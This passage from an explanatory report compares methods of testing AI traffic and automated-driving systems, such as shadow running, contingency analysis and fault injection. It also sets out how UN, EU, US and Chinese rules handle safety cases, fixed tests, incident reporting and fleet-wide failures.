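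Finally, operators need to know when the alarm system itself fails. NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, a standard written after the 2003 blackout, requires a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. A city could send a test alarm through the whole chain to the operator's screen every few minutes and have a separate device sound if the test alarm doesn't arrive. At FirstEnergy, this would have exposed the failure within minutes. NERC's current rules also give control-room operators the authority to approve planned outages of monitoring equipment, so maintenance staff should not switch it off without their knowledge.

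The table compares the main methods as a city might use them for its traffic signals.

| Method | Input | Timing | Risk to the public | Failures it can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests | Scenarios chosen by testers or found by a search program | Before installation and after each update | None, if the test has no link to the street | Faults in single parts, and cascades that the simulator can reproduce |
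| Shadow running | Live data | For weeks or months before the new controller takes over | Almost none, because nobody carries out the decisions | Bad single decisions under real conditions |
| Contingency analysis | An estimate of the network's current state and a list of possible failures | Every few minutes during operation | Low, but a wrong result can mislead operators | Overloads and spillback that the next failure would cause |
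| Live fault injection | Real traffic and a deliberate, limited fault | At planned times, with staff ready to stop it | Real, and highest where queues clear slowly | Backups that don't work, slow responses and unknown dependencies |

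## What regulators and standards require

Grid operators in North America must by law assess their network every 30 minutes. The main rules for automated cars and for AI in road traffic are newer, and most had not taken effect as of December 2026. Some of these rules set a fixed pass-or-fail test for the product, while others require the manufacturer to argue that its product is safe and leave an authority to judge the argument.

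### Two UN regulations on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved two texts on automated driving that share a technical core but differ in legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's briefing from May, explains the difference. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, probably including the EU, Japan and South Korea, and these countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Each country in that group decides whether to turn it into national law. A country that decides not to gives the forum its reason in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US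 road safety regulator.

The GTR passed by consensus, with the United States, China and the EU among those in favour and three countries abstaining, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. A formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object to the UN Regulation. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the new rules would probably enter into force in about a month.

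Both texts require a safety management system, meaning the manufacturer's procedures for finding and controlling risks over the whole life of the driving system, and auditors have to check it. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the draft GTR's "center of gravity". The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver.

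The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the test environments must meet credibility criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a late amendment to the GTR requires manufacturers to document what each simulation tool covers and its limits. A company that used SUMO, for example, would have to disclose that the program turns would-be crashes into emergency stops. The amendment also covers how the system responds to failures, including any redundancy and any use of different systems as backups. Asking whether the backup is a different system is useful because the backup at NATS ran the same code as the main system.

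In-service monitoring begins after release. Manufacturers must systematically collect information on safety-relevant events, investigate them, report them to the authorities and use the findings to update their list of hazards.

### One careful driver and 800 cars

Comparison with a careful human driver works well for a single car, but its meaning for a fleet is much less clear, because no human drives 800 cars at once. Inside Global Tech and UN News both describe the manufacturer's duties, but neither mentions a test in which many cars fail together.

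An authority could still ask for one. Inside Global Tech predicts that regulators will audit whether a manufacturer's scenarios cover "reasonably foreseeable conditions". After the incidents in San Francisco and Wuhan, a blackout or a lost connection that affects a whole fleet is plainly foreseeable. But this is weaker than a written requirement because it depends on the assessor thinking to ask.

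Regulators are still working on this. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a British paper from October that sorts remote support into categories, such as giving a car information and driving it remotely. The paper suggests possible new requirements for how a car performs when the support it expects does not arrive, so the approved text probably does not fully address the problem.

Another British paper lists open questions about the "mitigated risk condition", the state a car reaches when it ends a trip early, and about what the manufacturer must do afterwards. The answers will affect what authorities learn from monitoring. If only crashes and injuries trigger a report, most or all of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco would go unreported. Reporting every two-minute stop would leave the authority searching 1,593 reports for the blocked ambulance. A trigger based on the number of cars stopped in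 one district at the same time would be more useful than either.

The European Commission has proposed safety performance indicators that cover crashes and warning signs such as near misses. Researchers tested some of them on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time (a score of 0.883). This is a good result for predicting collisions, but a robotaxi stopped in front of a fire station may be at a safe distance from everything around it. Detecting that problem requires a fleet-level indicator, such as the number of cars waiting for an answer.

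The working group behind the two texts has a mandate for three more years. Its parent body sent the forum's November session a guidance document on the structure of safety cases and on monitoring after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### When a signal controller is high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers road infrastructure. Cars fall mainly under approval rules such as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which deals with the driving systems of fully automated vehicles.

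The EU AI Act sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply. Air traffic control, warehouses and airline crew scheduling do not appear in that category. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for the listed systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

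It is hard to say whether a program that optimises signal timings is a "safety component". In the 2024 text, the term covers a part that performs a safety function or one whose failure endangers people or property. An optimiser could meet the second condition, because bad timings can raise crash rates and create queues that delay ambulances.

A recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, supports the opposite reading. It describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in data centres. By that description, a conflict monitor that used AI would clearly be a safety component, but an optimiser would not, because its purpose is to reduce delay and the signals can't run without something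 to set their timings.

A supplier could add that the conflict monitor prevents the most dangerous error and that a fixed plan takes over if the optimiser fails. This argument is good for a single junction but weaker for a network, because the conflict monitor can't detect spillback and the fixed plan helps only if something triggers the switch in time. On balance the recital seems to favour the supplier, which would leave a controller exempt from the high-risk duties even though it can cause a cascade. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of what is and is not high-risk, which could settle the question for signals.

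### What the AI Act requires of a high-risk system

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. If the threshold is one spillback per 1,000 peak hours, then by the rule of three the provider needs 3,000 peak hours without a spillback to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets it. That is practical in a simulator but would take years at one real junction. The provider chooses the threshold itself and, for this category, also checks its own compliance without an outside body.

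Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. It also requires protection against manipulated inputs, such as the false vehicle counts in the Cologne experiments. The reference to other systems is the closest the Act comes to requiring a search for cascading failures. Testing a controller only alongside a neighbouring system that always works correctly would be a poor way to meet that requirement.

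Article 60 allows trials in real conditions before release if the national authority has approved the plan. Approval is automatic if the authority does not answer within 30 days. A trial can last six months, and the provider can extend it once by another six. Two of the conditions are hard to apply to traffic signals. Participants must give informed consent, but it is unclear whether everyone who drives through a junction is a participant. The provider must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, but an engineer who cancels a green light cannot undo the queue it has already caused.

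Once the system is in use, the provider has to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems. The 2024 text sets these deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the provider becomes aware of them:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
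| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health or property | 15 days |

The two-day reporting deadline would probably not apply to gridlock that clears by midnight, because the disruption is serious but hardly irreversible. The Act counts indirect harm, so if a jam delayed an ambulance and the patient died as a result, the provider would have ten days to report it. A city-wide jam in which nobody suffered serious harm might not be reportable, even though it would give authorities a valuable warning.

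### Guidance in the United States

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA has since begun updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. Proposed topics for the update include remote assistance, interactions with emergency responders and driving through roadworks. Waymo had trouble with all three in California.

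For infrastructure more broadly, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a profile, a version of its general framework for managing AI risks adapted to one field. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the plan in April. The profile will cover rigorous testing, fail-safe operation and "graceful degradation", meaning that a system gets worse gradually instead of collapsing. In one example, operators watch an AI monitoring system for changes that take it outside the conditions in which they verified it. Such a check might have caught Waymo's confirmation rule as the fleet grew. The two-page note describes infrastructure as physically distributed and gives the example of data centres that avoid overloading fragile utilities, but it does not mention cascading failures.

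In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and signals. The agencies advise operators to understand how AI can fail, consider whether a task needs it, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a fail-safe way to run the equipment. This advice is sensible, but operators are not required to follow it.

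### China's mandatory standard

According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published GB 44721-2026, its mandatory standard for automated driving, on 30 July 2026 and will apply it to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It covers cars, buses and lorries that drive themselves without constant human supervision in some or all of the conditions they are designed for. TechNode reports that the standard also covers remote assistance.

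Under a rule in the June draft, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must carry out a reasonable control strategy with its onboard system and may not leave the problem to remote staff, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in July. The cars in Wuhan did act on their own when they lost contact, by stopping where they were. If stopping in a traffic lane counts as "reasonable", the rule would change little.

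For systems that rely on a person to take over, the published standard requires the car to be able to change lanes as part of its emergency manoeuvre if that person does not respond. This gives the car a better chance of getting out of the way. However, a test of a single car does not check whether a hundred cars doing this at once would all have somewhere to stop.

China uses both a review of the safety case and conformity tests under the version of its rules that IGARR's *China* (2026) described in March. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a Chinese delegate told a UN meeting in January that the national rules add more detailed provisions to the draft GTR.

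### The case for fixed tests

A fixed test gives every supplier the same task and the same pass mark. A city could require that the queue never reaches the upstream junction when 900 cars an hour arrive and one of two exit lanes is blocked for 20 minutes. It could then rank the suppliers by queue length. An inspector doesn't need to understand the software to reject a controller that fails, and the supplier can't easily dispute the result in court.

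This matters more as the software becomes harder to inspect. In October Japan asked the UN working group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from recognising a pedestrian to turning the wheel. In its paper, Japan raised the concern that investigators may struggle to reproduce such a system's decisions or find the root cause of an accident. Engineers can still measure whether the vehicle stops in time, even though they can hardly argue from internal logic that nobody can follow.

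The drawback is that suppliers know the test and can train for it. Rodrigues and Azevedo's controller, for instance, would probably have passed a test built around the one blockage it had trained on. A regulator can reduce this problem by publishing the ranges and keeping the exact values secret until the day of the test, but it still has to think of including the blockage.

### The case for argued safety cases

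In March the Japanese co-chair of the working group explained that the draft UN regulations rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). They do so because no fixed list of tests can cover everything a car may meet on an open road.

A safety case also presents test results together with the assumptions behind them. The table shows part of a safety case for a robotaxi company, with invented figures.

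| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Cars that wait for help in a blackout will not block emergency routes |
| Argument | Staff answer requests faster than they arrive, so few cars wait at once |
| Evidence | A drill in which staff answered 240 requests an hour |
| Assumption | The fleet has at most 300 cars, each sending one request every two hours in a blackout |
| Monitoring | Review the argument before the fleet passes 300 cars |

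The argument holds for 300 cars but would fail at 800. A certificate from the original drill would still show a pass, but under the safety case the company must reopen the question at 301 cars. If the company also monitors requests, it may find that each car sends two an hour instead of one every two hours, in which case even 300 cars are far too many.

But the company writes the argument, and an assessor may not notice a missing claim. If the case leaves out the hotline for firefighters, the hotline can fail even when the case has no flaws in what it covers. Long arguments are also fragile. If a case needs ten independent assumptions and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent. And two companies' cases are very hard to compare if they make different claims about different assumptions.

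Enforcement is another weak point. A British paper from September found that UN Regulation No. 185 contains some requirements with no specific provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions with no matching requirement. In ordinary signal testing, the table that links requirements to test cases is meant to prevent such gaps. Because countries recognise one another's approvals, a lenient reading by one country's authority could also allow a car onto roads in many other countries.

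Software updates make the choice harder. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI in vehicles through a company's internal processes, so that each change to a model would not need a new approval. This would suit software that changes every month, but Waymo's repeated trouble at construction zones shows that a company's own fixes can fail. Adding a short fixed test after each update, based on past incidents, would cost little.

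Fixed tests and safety cases can work together, as they do in China. Even the GTR provides for confirmatory tests on a track. Fixed tests are best for failures that have already happened and that a regulator can measure, such as a lost connection. An authority could disconnect 100 simulated cars at once, count the roads they block and set a limit on how many they may block. The safety case could then cover the less predictable hazards.

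Rules can also apply to the operator's daily work instead of the product, as they do for power grids. An inspector can check compliance with the grid's 30-minute rule from a log, without judging an argument or running a test. A similar rule could require a robotaxi company to calculate every half hour whether its staff could handle the cars' requests for help if any one district lost power, and to take cars off the road if the staff could not.
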